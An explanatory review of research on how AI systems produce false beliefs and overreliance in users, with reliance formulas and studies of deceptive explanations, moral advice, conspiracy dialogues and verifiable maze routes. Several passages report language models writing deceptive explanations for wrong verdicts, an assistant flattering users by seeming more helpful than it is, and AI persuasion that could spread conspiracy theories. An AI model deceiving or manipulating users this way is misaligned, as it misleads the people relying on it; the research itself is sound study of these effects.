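# Designing AI Interactions That Make Users Reason, as a Guard Against Deceptive Effects

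## Deceptive effects, over-trust and how they are measured

People who use an AI system can end up believing something false, or trusting the system more than its record justifies, even if no one has lied to them. A chatbot may give a fluent answer that leaves out an important exception, or a decision aid may present its wrong recommendations in the same format as its right ones. Some remedies try to make users reason about the system's output. The system might give explanations that users can check, ask a question instead of stating a conclusion, withhold its answer until the user has thought about the case, or set out the arguments on both sides. Designers can also write rules that limit which subjects the system discusses and what it claims. Most of these ideas aim at rational engagement, which means influencing people through reasons that they can evaluate and that the design prompts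 them to evaluate.

To test whether such designs help, researchers first have to define what the designs should reduce. A design can improve one of deception, trust and reliance while making another worse, but researchers sometimes write about the three as if they were the same.

### Deceptive effects

A deceptive effect is a false belief about the world or the AI system that interacting with the system produces in a user, whether or not anyone intended it. It therefore differs from lying, which requires intent. Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, define intentional deception strictly, as one agent trying to make another believe something the first takes to be false, in order to reach some further goal. They hold that chatbots lack the mental capacities this requires. Chatbots can have deceptive effects whether or not that is true of current models.

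Error is also distinct from a deceptive effect, because it is a property of the output rather than of the user's beliefs. A wrong answer creates no false belief if the user recognizes that it is wrong, but an accurate answer can create one. For example, if a correct list of a drug's benefits omits its side effects, the reader may conclude that it has none.

Deceptive interface designs, which researchers call "dark patterns", are tricks in the layout of a page or app that lead people into choices they did not mean to make, often losing money or privacy as a result. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue that chatbots move deception from visible design elements into ordinary conversation. The ease and friendliness that make a chatbot pleasant to use can also make people forget they are talking to a machine, and users contribute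 by filling the gaps with their own social expectations. This is a position paper without data, but it identifies a practical difficulty for designers, who cannot simply remove a misleading element that also helps the user.

The word "banality" comes from the media scholar Natale (2021), in *Deceitful Media*. He opens with Google's 2018 demonstration of Duplex, a program that booked a hair appointment by telephone in a synthetic voice with pauses and hesitations. Commentators argued over whether the program had really passed as human. For Natale this is the wrong test, since AI products deceive in less obvious ways even when everybody knows that they are machines. He calls this "banal deception" and gives it five features:

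- It is ordinary, a part of everyday use that nobody remarks on.
- It has some value for the user. A voice assistant that people can address socially fits more easily into a household.
- Users are oblivious to it, in the sense that they do not think of it as deception.
- It has "low definition": a voice without a face leaves people room to imagine a character behind it.
- Designers build it in, working from a picture of how users perceive and react.

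In a later article, *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) extends the idea to media in general. He argues that most theories treat deception as communication that has gone wrong, through a lie or a fault. His counterexample is cinema, which deceives viewers when it works as intended, because engineers exploited the limits of human vision to make a fast series of still pictures look like movement.

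Natale himself raises the objection that this stretches "deception" until it covers all perception. He replies that deception lies on a spectrum, with fraud at one end, and that whether a case is acceptable depends on the outcome of its deceptive effects. The reply is reasonable, but it makes measurement harder, because people can take part in banal deception without holding a false belief, as when someone wishes Siri goodnight knowing that Siri does not sleep. Such cases do not count as deceptive effects in the sense used here.

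### A survey of people who noticed

Zhan and colleagues studied the concept among ChatGPT users and widened it. Natale's AI examples mostly concern what people attribute to the machine, such as personality or gender, whereas Zhan and colleagues count false, inaccurate or misleading information about any subject. They surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States and then interviewed 12 of them, in January and February 2024.

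Respondents to the survey picked the types of deceptive response they had encountered from a fixed list. Over-simplification was the most common, picked by 118 of the 220 (54%). Outdated information followed with 104 (47% in the results chart, but 42% in the text), then factual inaccuracies with 87, misleading implications with 59 and fabricated stories with 36. Half of the respondents had encountered such responses while using ChatGPT for research. Only about 9% always checked its answers. After a deceptive response, 54% kept using the system as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

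These percentages do not show how common deceptive effects are, because the survey included only people who said they had already encountered deceptive responses. Even with different recruitment, a survey like this cannot detect the false beliefs people still hold, which matter most, because people can report a deceptive answer only once they have seen through it. It is also doubtful whether the most common category, over-simplified answers, always counts as a deceptive effect, since such an answer may leave a reader annoyed and under-informed without creating a false belief.

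The interviews give more direct evidence of the deceptive effect. Partly correct answers troubled people most. A marketing manager asked for the leading thinkers in her industry and got a list that mixed real names with invented ones. Nine interviewees decided whether to check an answer based on how much was at stake. Only one interviewee, a solicitor, checked nearly everything in detail, and even he admitted that he would take ChatGPT's response "as the truth" on unfamiliar subjects. Four people trusted the system less after they noticed inaccuracies, while a few others came to trust it more as they found it useful.

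### Quick and effortful thinking

Most designs that try to make users reason assume some version of two-process theory, which distinguishes quick thinking ("System 1"), based on habit and mental shortcuts, from effortful thinking ("System 2"), in which a person deliberates and weighs arguments. Zhan and colleagues use this theory to explain banal deception. They argue that a chatbot's fluent, human-like replies keep people in quick thinking and give them no cue to deliberate. They add the "truth default", an idea from research on lying between people, which holds that listeners take statements as true until something seems off. If false beliefs form this way, a design should give users a cue to deliberate.

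Narwane and colleagues cite the survey as a finding that language models exploit the truth default, but this remains an assumption in this work. The respondents answered questions about what they had encountered, and nobody measured how they were thinking at the time.

The main criticism of the theory is that speed, lack of awareness and error need not go together. Earlier researchers had explained social behaviour towards computers as "mindless". Natale objects that this draws too rigid a line, because users also play along with voice assistants knowingly and reflectively. A second difficulty is that people weigh the effort of thinking against what a correct answer is worth to them, according to research on mental effort that Raees and Papangelis (2026) summarise in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments. People are less likely to accept a wrong output when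 it could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

If quick acceptance of an AI's answer is a slip, an interruption should help. If it is closer to a decision about how to use limited effort, the same interruption makes the system more work to use, and a better design would make checking easier. In either case, effortful thinking doesn't guarantee truth, since a person can think hard about a misleading explanation and come out more convinced.

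### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Over-trust is an attitude in which the user's confidence in the system exceeds what its reliability warrants, while overreliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output when it is wrong. The two often occur together, but Raees and Papangelis describe how one can occur without the other. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or may have to rely on a system they trust little.

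*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates, during the conversation, how far the user's trust exceeds the system's trustworthiness. Both are scored from 0 to 1, and the program reports over-trust when the first exceeds the second by more than a set threshold. This definition is clear, but the estimate of trust mixes what users think with what they do. How often the user accepts outputs carries about 85% of the weight, and the user's own ratings carry 15%. A person who accepts everything because a deadline is near would therefore register as over-trusting, whatever they think of the chatbot. The estimate of trustworthiness is also fragile. It starts from a general benchmark and then moves with an observer's judgements, so it does not directly measure the quality of the answers. Ding and colleagues, who tried the program in 15 sessions, count that starting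 point among the design's shortcomings.

Behaviour is easier to measure, at least where each case has a right answer, because the system's output is either right or wrong and the user either accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is usually measured as the share of wrong outputs that users accept, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs that they reject. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. Because the two rates have different denominators, a change in one is little guide to the total number of mistakes without knowing how often the system errs.

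### When less overreliance makes decisions worse

In a hypothetical task with two possible answers per case, a user who rejects a wrong output automatically gives the right answer. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. With the existing design, users accept 95% of the right outputs and 70% of the wrong ones. A new design, meant to make them think, lowers these rates to 85% and 40%.

| Out of 100 cases | Existing design | New design |
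|---|---|---|
| Right output, accepted | 76 | 68 |
| Right output, rejected (user is wrong) | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong output, accepted (user is wrong) | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong output, rejected | 6 | 12 |
| **Correct final answers** | **82** | **80** |

Overreliance has fallen by 30 percentage points, but accuracy has dropped from 82% to 80%, no better than the AI would have done alone. The new design prevents six mistakes but causes eight. Because right outputs are four times as common as wrong ones, a modest rise in unjustified rejections outweighs a large fall in unjustified acceptances.

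The general condition takes one line. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. Let $a$ be the number of percentage points by which the design lowers acceptance of right outputs, and $b$ the number by which it lowers acceptance of wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$q\,b-(1-q)\,a$$

percentage points. This is positive only if

$$q>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $a=10$ and $b=30$, the break-even error rate is 10/40, so if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the design helps only where the AI is wrong in more than 25% of cases. It would raise accuracy by two percentage points with a system that errs in 30% of cases, but lower it by six with one that errs in 10%. A design that improved accuracy with last year's model can therefore reduce it with this year's if the new model errs less often, even if users respond to the design in the same way.

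Costs are seldom equal, of course. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs $k$ times as much as rejecting a right one. Each prevented acceptance now counts $k$ times, and the break-even point becomes

$$q^{*}=\frac{a}{a+k\,b}.$$

If a wrong acceptance is twice as bad as a wrong rejection, the design is worthwhile once the AI errs in more than about 14% of cases. If it is five times as bad, the figure is about 6%. In the example, where the AI errs in 20% of cases, the new design prevents six wrong acceptances but adds eight wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance is more than one and a third times as bad as a wrong rejection. A radiologist who thinks a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second scan could gladly accept the loss of accuracy, provided that the outputs are all-clears. Where the system's typical error is a false alarm, a wrong acceptance is the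 less serious mistake. If it is half as bad as a wrong rejection, the break-even error rate rises to 40%.

Some of the formula's simplifications favor the new design. With more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong output may still not find the right one. If users find it only half the time, the break-even point at equal costs is again 40%. The formula also leaves out the time that extra thinking takes and treats the acceptance rates as fixed, although people who meet more errors may well become warier without any help from the designer.

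Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from the problem that the same data can suggest both under-reliance and over-reliance. In many experiments, people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests under-reliance, since following the AI more often would have helped. But when researchers sort the mistakes, they find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong outputs, which is usually defined as over-reliance.

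Guo and colleagues measure separately how often people follow the AI and how well they choose when to follow it. The first is the probability that a person adopts the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. For the second, they compare real users with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information. They calculate the best payoff this decision-maker could achieve with complete freedom, and the best payoff if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real users did. The difference between these two payoffs is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The difference between the second payoff and what users actually achieved is the loss from following the AI on the wrong occasions. Because both losses are measured in payoff, mistakes that lower the payoff only slightly add little to either.

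The worked example shows why the separation is useful. Under the new design, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs grew from 25 points to 45, so by this rough measure users have become better at telling good outputs from bad. But total acceptance fell from 90 cases to 76, and users now reject too many outputs. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge the AI's accuracy may need to see its record on test cases, while people who do not bother to work through individual cases may need better incentives or a step that makes them think.

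### What trust questionnaires leave out

A trust questionnaire typically asks people to rate statements about a system, which yields an overall impression, but reliance varies from case to case. Two users can give identical ratings even if one accepts every output and the other rejects most of the wrong ones. The ratings also depend on the user's own view of the system's performance, which may be mistaken, and a study of over-trust is meant to detect that mistake. Raees and Papangelis conclude that users can express high trust in a system that agrees with them without this indicating appropriate reliance. A fall in trust ratings after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that people accept fewer wrong outputs, since it could equally mean that they have become suspicious of correct ones.

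Their review covers only experiments published since 2018 that include a behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, but the measures still vary a good deal. Sixteen of the 22 studies report the accuracy of final decisions. Eight report how often users agreed with the AI, which does not by itself show whether users were right to agree. Thirteen measure over-reliance but only eight measure under-reliance, so at least five studies count the mistakes a design prevents without directly counting those it may cause. Some of these studies may still reveal the added mistakes through accuracy or another measure. Readers cannot work out a break-even point from a study that reports only over-reliance.

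Counting acceptances doesn't distinguish users who would have given the same wrong answer without the AI from those who gave up a correct answer because of it. In ten of the studies, users therefore answer before they see the output, so the analysis can be limited to cases where only one of the two is correct. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and a correct output in which the user switches to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and a wrong output in which the user keeps the first answer. Two further studies sort the cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

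Asking people for a first answer is itself an intervention, though, because it makes them think before they see what the AI proposes. Some designs against overreliance do nearly the same thing on purpose. Twenty of the 22 studies used this two-step procedure at least in part, so their baseline figures may well understate how readily people accept outputs in ordinary use, where most people just ask and read. Participants were mostly laypeople in 20 of the studies. Seven studies simulated the AI, which let the researchers choose its error rate, and the balance of benefits and harms depends on that rate.

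All these measures require an output that is either right or wrong and a user who either accepts or rejects it. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI often meets neither condition. The marketing manager could have kept her whole list of real and invented names, thrown it away, or removed the names she did not recognise, at the risk of removing a real one. Researchers could score such a case name by name, but they would first have to establish which names were real, and for a long answer to an open question there may be no agreed list to check against.

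## When giving reasons informs and when it deceives

Researchers who want AI systems to make users reason rely on an argument that they seldom write out in full. It has three premises:

1. AI systems produce deceptive effects by bypassing users' reasoning.
2. Designers can build interactions that prompt users to reason.
3. Users who reason about a faulty output detect the fault.

The conclusion is that such interactions reduce deceptive effects. It logically requires only the last two premises, but the claim about bypassing makes the claim about detection plausible. If false beliefs form because people aren't reasoning, getting them to reason should help. That support disappears if people can also reason their way into a false belief.

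### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Ethicists usually distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes rational persuasion as appealing to reason and argument, and manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, and that manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy.

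The word "deliberately" excludes deceptive effects that nobody intended. For example, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how an assistant built to satisfy its user may say things that make it seem more helpful than it is.

Many philosophers identify manipulation by asking whether the influence bypassed rational deliberation, but it is hard to say what counts as bypassing. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) cites Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking bypass rational decision-making, though it isn't obvious that such pictures manipulate anyone. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises a similar problem about testimony, since people believe much of what others tell them without consciously weighing it, and ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation. The paper concludes that the bypassing test counts some innocent influence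 as manipulation and misses some manipulative cases.

The hardest case for the argument is a user who deliberates on merely apparent reasons, which would support the conclusion if they were true. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit. The chatbot cites a rule that doesn't exist and lists three conditions for applying it. She compares each condition with her situation, finds that all three hold, and concludes that the landlord may keep the money. She has reasoned carefully and correctly from the rule, but she could not have told from the experience of reasoning that it was fabricated.

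On the ordinary meaning of "bypassing", the first premise is false as a general claim, although it may describe many cases in which people accept a fluent answer without thinking it over. Someone could defend the premise by saying that the chatbot did bypass her reasoning, since it deprived her of the facts that good reasoning needs. But this makes "bypassing" mean "misleading", so the premise becomes true by definition and gives designers no reason to expect that more deliberation will help.

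The success condition has the same problem, because the fabricated rule withstood the tenant's scrutiny. An exchange counts as rational engagement because of its process, so rational engagement can still end in a false belief. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* accepts this limit for rational persuasion, which it says can cause harm when people don't have access to all the important information.

### Valid arguments with false premises

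Logic offers a more exact way to describe what the tenant checked and what she didn't. An argument has logical validity if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It has soundness if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Suppose a chatbot gives a person picking mushrooms this argument:

- Every mushroom that grows on wood is safe to eat.
- This mushroom grows on wood.
- Therefore this mushroom is safe to eat.

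With $W$ for "grows on wood", $S$ for "safe to eat" and $a$ for the mushroom in question, the form is

$$\forall x\,(W(x)\rightarrow S(x)),\quad W(a)\;\vdash\;S(a).$$

Any argument of this form is valid, whatever $W$ and $S$ stand for. A person can therefore confirm the logic without knowing anything about mushrooms, but they also learn nothing about mushrooms by doing so. The first premise is false because the funeral bell, *Galerina marginata*, grows on rotting wood and can kill. Someone who checks only whether the conclusion follows will approve the argument and may eat the mushroom.

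Checking the logic would expose the flaw in a different argument: many edible mushrooms grow on wood, this one grows on wood, therefore it is safe. Both premises could be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The conclusion could still be true, because the mushroom might be an edible oyster mushroom. A user who rejects every output with an invalid explanation will reject some correct ones, which is under-reliance.

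A strict test of validity would also reject most of the good reasons people give. A doctor who infers influenza from a fever, aching muscles and a local outbreak has strong evidence, but it does not guarantee the diagnosis. And soundness guarantees only that the stated conclusion is true, so a sound argument can still mislead by omission, as an accurate list of a drug's benefits can.

### False explanations of news headlines

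Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested what happens when an AI system gives reasons for a wrong verdict. In the study, 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. One group saw only a true-or-false verdict, while the other also saw an explanation. About half of the explanations supported the wrong verdict, which participants learned only at the end.

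GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the explanations by completing the sentences "This is true because…" and "This is false because…". The researchers then selected and fact-checked the explanations, which left 28 headlines, each with one honest explanation and one "deceptive" explanation that argued for the wrong verdict. The regression coefficients in the paper's appendix give the following average ratings after feedback.

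| | Correct verdict alone | Correct verdict, explained | Wrong verdict alone | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True headlines** | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| **False headlines** | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |

The wrong verdict alone caused most of the harm. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount. These changes are small on a scale from 1 to 5, but they were enough to make people rate false headlines above true ones. People who saw only the wrong verdict still rated true headlines slightly higher. Honest explanations helped less than deceptive ones hurt, by 0.15 points for true headlines and 0.07 for false ones.

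The paper's text gives larger coefficients, 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones. These are interaction terms, so each measures the difference between two effects, not a change in the average rating. For false headlines, an explanation raised the average rating by 0.25 points when the verdict was wrong and lowered it by 0.07 points when the verdict was right, a difference of 0.32.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, because participants revised their ratings more after reading deceptive explanations, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is less convincing, because if participants already leaned the right way, an honest explanation left them little to revise.

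Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements. Wrong verdicts influenced them strongly, but explanations added no significant effect. The trivia material may be faulty. An example in the preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

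### Whether people noticed bad logic

The researchers also sorted the explanations by logical validity. One deceptive explanation supported the false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" with the claim that the organization was launching a bus tour for a different campaign. Even if that claim were true, the headline would not follow from it.

In the 2025 version, published at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, people believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (β = −0.35, p = 0.02). This coefficient is an interaction term too, and the average ratings differ by about 0.23 points. The preprint contradicts itself about this effect. Its heading says that invalid deceptive explanations decrease belief in false headlines, and the coefficient is negative, but a sentence in the text, corrected in the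 2025 version, says that they increase it.

This gives only limited support to the claim that people who reason detect faults. The protection did not extend to true headlines, where invalid arguments for disbelief lowered ratings about as much as valid ones. The result for false headlines is also open to doubt. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were attached to different headlines, some of which may have been easier to doubt. In addition, according to the paper's text, the analysis covers only ratings made with an explanation, but the table reports 11,780 observations, the number for the whole headline experiment.

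Participants also took a three-item version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. High scorers were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. This is only weak evidence against the claim about detection, because three puzzles crudely measure how reflective a person generally is and do not show whether they thought hard about a given headline.

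People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains this. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel more knowledgeable.

Even if the result about validity holds up, it offers limited reassurance, because it depends on the AI system making visible mistakes in logic, and models newer than GPT-3 probably make fewer of them. If an explanation is logically valid but false, readers can't detect the falsehood from the text alone.

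### Moral advice with and without a justification

The headline experiment suggests that reasons can add to the influence of a verdict. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that they added nothing measurable. In its experiment, run in May 2023, 1,269 participants considered one dilemma: is it right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people?

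Before answering, each participant read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. Some versions recommended sacrificing the stranger and others advised against it. The researchers either kept ChatGPT's argument or cut it, and they attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows the share of participants who judged it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
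|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Removing the argument did not significantly change this gap, which was, if anything, wider without it for both sources. Participants found advice with an argument more plausible but were no more likely to follow it. For ChatGPT, the average plausibility rating was 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without, on a scale from 0 to 6.

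Krügel and colleagues think that people follow advice to escape the discomfort of a dilemma, and then tell themselves that the advice was sensible. They cite as evidence that participants who followed advice that included an argument rated it more plausible if they believed it came from ChatGPT (4.31) than from a moral advisor (3.79), although the words were identical. People may also be more impressed by the same words from a chatbot because they expect less of it.

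The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so these judgements are not deceptive effects and the experiment cannot measure overreliance. The description of the dilemma already gives the main considerations on each side, so a few sentences of argument may have added little. Still, the result bears on the claim that an interaction can prompt reasoning, because putting reasons on the screen is not enough to make people use them. Asking people whether an argument was plausible also doesn't reveal whether it influenced them.

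### When the user has something to check against

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied explanations designed to mislead. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions from fields such as medicine, business, law and mathematics, each with an AI system's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong, with explanations meant to make them credible. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had mainly based it on.

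Participants based around 65% of their ratings on the explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. When participants relied on prior knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

So people who considered the explanation did not, on average, detect the fault, while people with independent knowledge often did. Similarly, participants trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more than right ones on hard questions.

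Trust also varied by field. In mathematics and logic, where a reader can test the steps on the page, trust fell from 4.98 for right answers to 3.95 for wrong ones. In biology and medicine, where a reader has to know the facts, wrong answers received more trust than right ones (5.10 against 4.76). The difference between checking logic and checking facts doesn't fully explain this pattern, because participants also distrusted wrong answers about politics and history, which depend heavily on facts, perhaps because they knew more history than medicine.

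Several features of the study limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, a far higher share than people would meet in a useful product. The researchers removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, so the results describe a bad case rather than an average one. Participants reported what their trust was based on, and the experiment with moral advice gives some reason to doubt such self-reports. Fan and colleagues also measured trust, not reliance, so their results are evidence of over-trust but don't show how many wrong answers participants would have acted on.

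### Dialogues that reduce false beliefs

The evidence so far makes reasons look either dangerous or useless. The strongest evidence that they can help comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Many psychologists have held that people believe such theories to satisfy needs, such as control or certainty, and that counterevidence therefore has little effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they did not address the particular evidence each believer found convincing.

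The two main experiments included 2,190 people in the United States who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and explained why they found it credible. The AI system GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The system then tried to persuade them that the theory was wrong by responding to their evidence, in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes on average. A control group talked to the system about something unrelated instead.

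Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group, and the average effect lasted at least two months. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton objected that most participants still believed the theory and that the needs behind the belief remained. The figures support his first point, since nearly three-quarters stayed at or above the midpoint. But a drop of this size suggests that believers don't ignore evidence altogether.

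The experiment did not establish whether the evidence itself persuaded people. They might instead have deferred to a seemingly neutral machine, or enjoyed a patient and friendly conversation. Participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more, which is consistent with deference, but belief also fell among those with minimal trust in AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a later test in which belief fell whether or not people recognized they were talking to an AI.

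Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated the cause by changing one feature of the original treatment at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 participants in total. In different conditions they

- warned participants that the AI system would try to change their minds
- presented the conversation as a debate
- told the system to inform people and not to persuade them
- cut the length of its replies by about half
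- replaced the conversation with one tailored message
- told the system to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning.

Only the last change substantially reduced the effect, even though the system still told participants that their theory was false. In the other experiments, by contrast, a verdict without reasons produced most of the effect (for headlines) or all of it (for the moral dilemma). One possible explanation is that the conspiracy believers already had a position and evidence for it, which a bare denial did not address, while people reading an unfamiliar headline had much less to give up. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

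The word "only" also needs some care. The conditions in the first experiment had about 130 to 160 participants each, apart from the larger baseline group. The researchers chose these numbers to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller losses, for instance from shorter replies.

All participants, including those who received the single message, first wrote down what they believed and why, which required them to reason. The control group did this too and barely changed its views, so writing out the reasons was not enough without counterevidence. But the success of the single message does not show whether counterevidence would work as well on people who had not first put their reasons into words. That question matters for designs that ask users to think before they see an answer.

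The AI system always argued against the conspiracy theory, which is the more serious gap in the evidence on deceptive effects. A person who examined the evidence and a person who gave way to any detailed, well-organized argument would both have lowered their rating. The experiments therefore show that people respond to reasons, but not whether they can tell good reasons from bad ones. Costello, Pennycook and Rand warn, according to MIT Sloan, that the same technology could persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

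To measure discernment, an experiment has to have the AI system argue for both true and false claims, as the headline study did, and compare how far people's beliefs move toward each. A design succeeds only if it reduces the persuasiveness of false explanations more than that of true ones. In the study of misleading explanations, participants came closest to telling the two apart when they could compare the answer with something they already knew. For users who lack that knowledge, a designer would have to supply something else to compare it with, such as a source they can open or a step they can verify.

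## Explanations that users can check

In the study of misleading explanations, people who judged an answer by its explanation trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. Such explanations give people a reason to accept an answer without helping them tell whether it is right.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, using explanations written by ChatGPT. They gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions each, with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI model suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were right. Adding a paragraph of explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 78%, and of wrong answers from 78% to 83%. People probably accepted so many wrong answers even without an explanation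 because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer.

Overreliance therefore rose, but the explanations still improved decisions overall. By the break-even arithmetic for acceptance rates, explanations with these effects would raise accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than about 70% of cases. But the explanations improved decisions mostly by making people agree with Theta more often, which an instruction to follow Theta would also have done. An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they can check it with less effort than it takes to work out the answer.

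### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is closer to a choice than a cognitive bias, because people weigh effort against the value of a correct answer. Researchers had often attributed overreliance to biases such as a tendency to trust any system that explains itself. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, many explanations failed in earlier experiments because they saved no effort. For example, checking a written explanation of an answer about a text can take as much effort as reading the text.

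A simple model makes the trade-off exact. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer, $c$ the cost of checking the explanation, and $t$ the cost of doing the task without the AI. Suppose that checking always reveals an error, and that people who do the task themselves get it right. The expected costs are then

$$\text{accept: } pL,\qquad \text{check: } c+pt,\qquad \text{do it alone: } t.$$

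The term $pt$ is there because a user who finds an error still has to do the task. Checking is the cheapest option if

$$c<(1-p)\,t\quad\text{and}\quad c<p\,(L-t).$$

Checking has to take clearly less effort than doing the task, and errors have to be likely and serious enough to be worth looking for.

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for the deadline for a tax form. The chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, finding the date herself would take 10 minutes, and missing the deadline would mean an extra hour of work for her. The table gives the expected time lost, in minutes, first for this case and then with one detail changed at a time.

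| Situation | Accept | Check | Do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 2 minutes | 12 | **4** | 10 |
| Checking takes 9 minutes | 12 | 11 | **10** |
| A missed deadline costs only 15 minutes | **3** | 4 | 10 |
| The chatbot is wrong only 3% of the time | **1.8** | 2.3 | 10 |
| Checking reveals only half of the errors | 12 | **9** | 10 |

In two of these situations the owner does best to accept the answer without checking it, even though an experimenter would count every wrong answer she accepts as overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to this usual way of measuring reliance. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI where it can be expected to do better than they would, whether or not its answer turns out to be right.

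If checking reveals no errors, the owner loses 14 minutes on average, two more than by accepting the answer unchecked. Checking also revealed no errors for the tenant who compared her situation with a fabricated rule.

### Mazes with a visible mistake

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies, with 731 participants in total. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could see the mistake.

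In a study with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in the small or medium ones. The result for small mazes fits the theory, because people can solve them about as easily as they can check a route. But the researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes, and afterwards suggested that these might not have been hard enough. This is a weakness of the theory, because anyone can explain away a failed prediction like this unless they measure effort separately. The last study, with 76 people, partly addressed this by estimating how much money an explanation was worth to participants. They valued explanations more in harder mazes and when the explanations were easier to follow.

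Overreliance depended a good deal on how the AI presented the route. When the AI gave the same kind of route as a list of words ("left, up, right"), overreliance was no lower than with the bare answer. In a small exploratory test with 15 participants, the AI showed the part of the route beyond the wall in blue, and no one accepted a wrong exit. In a test of payment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

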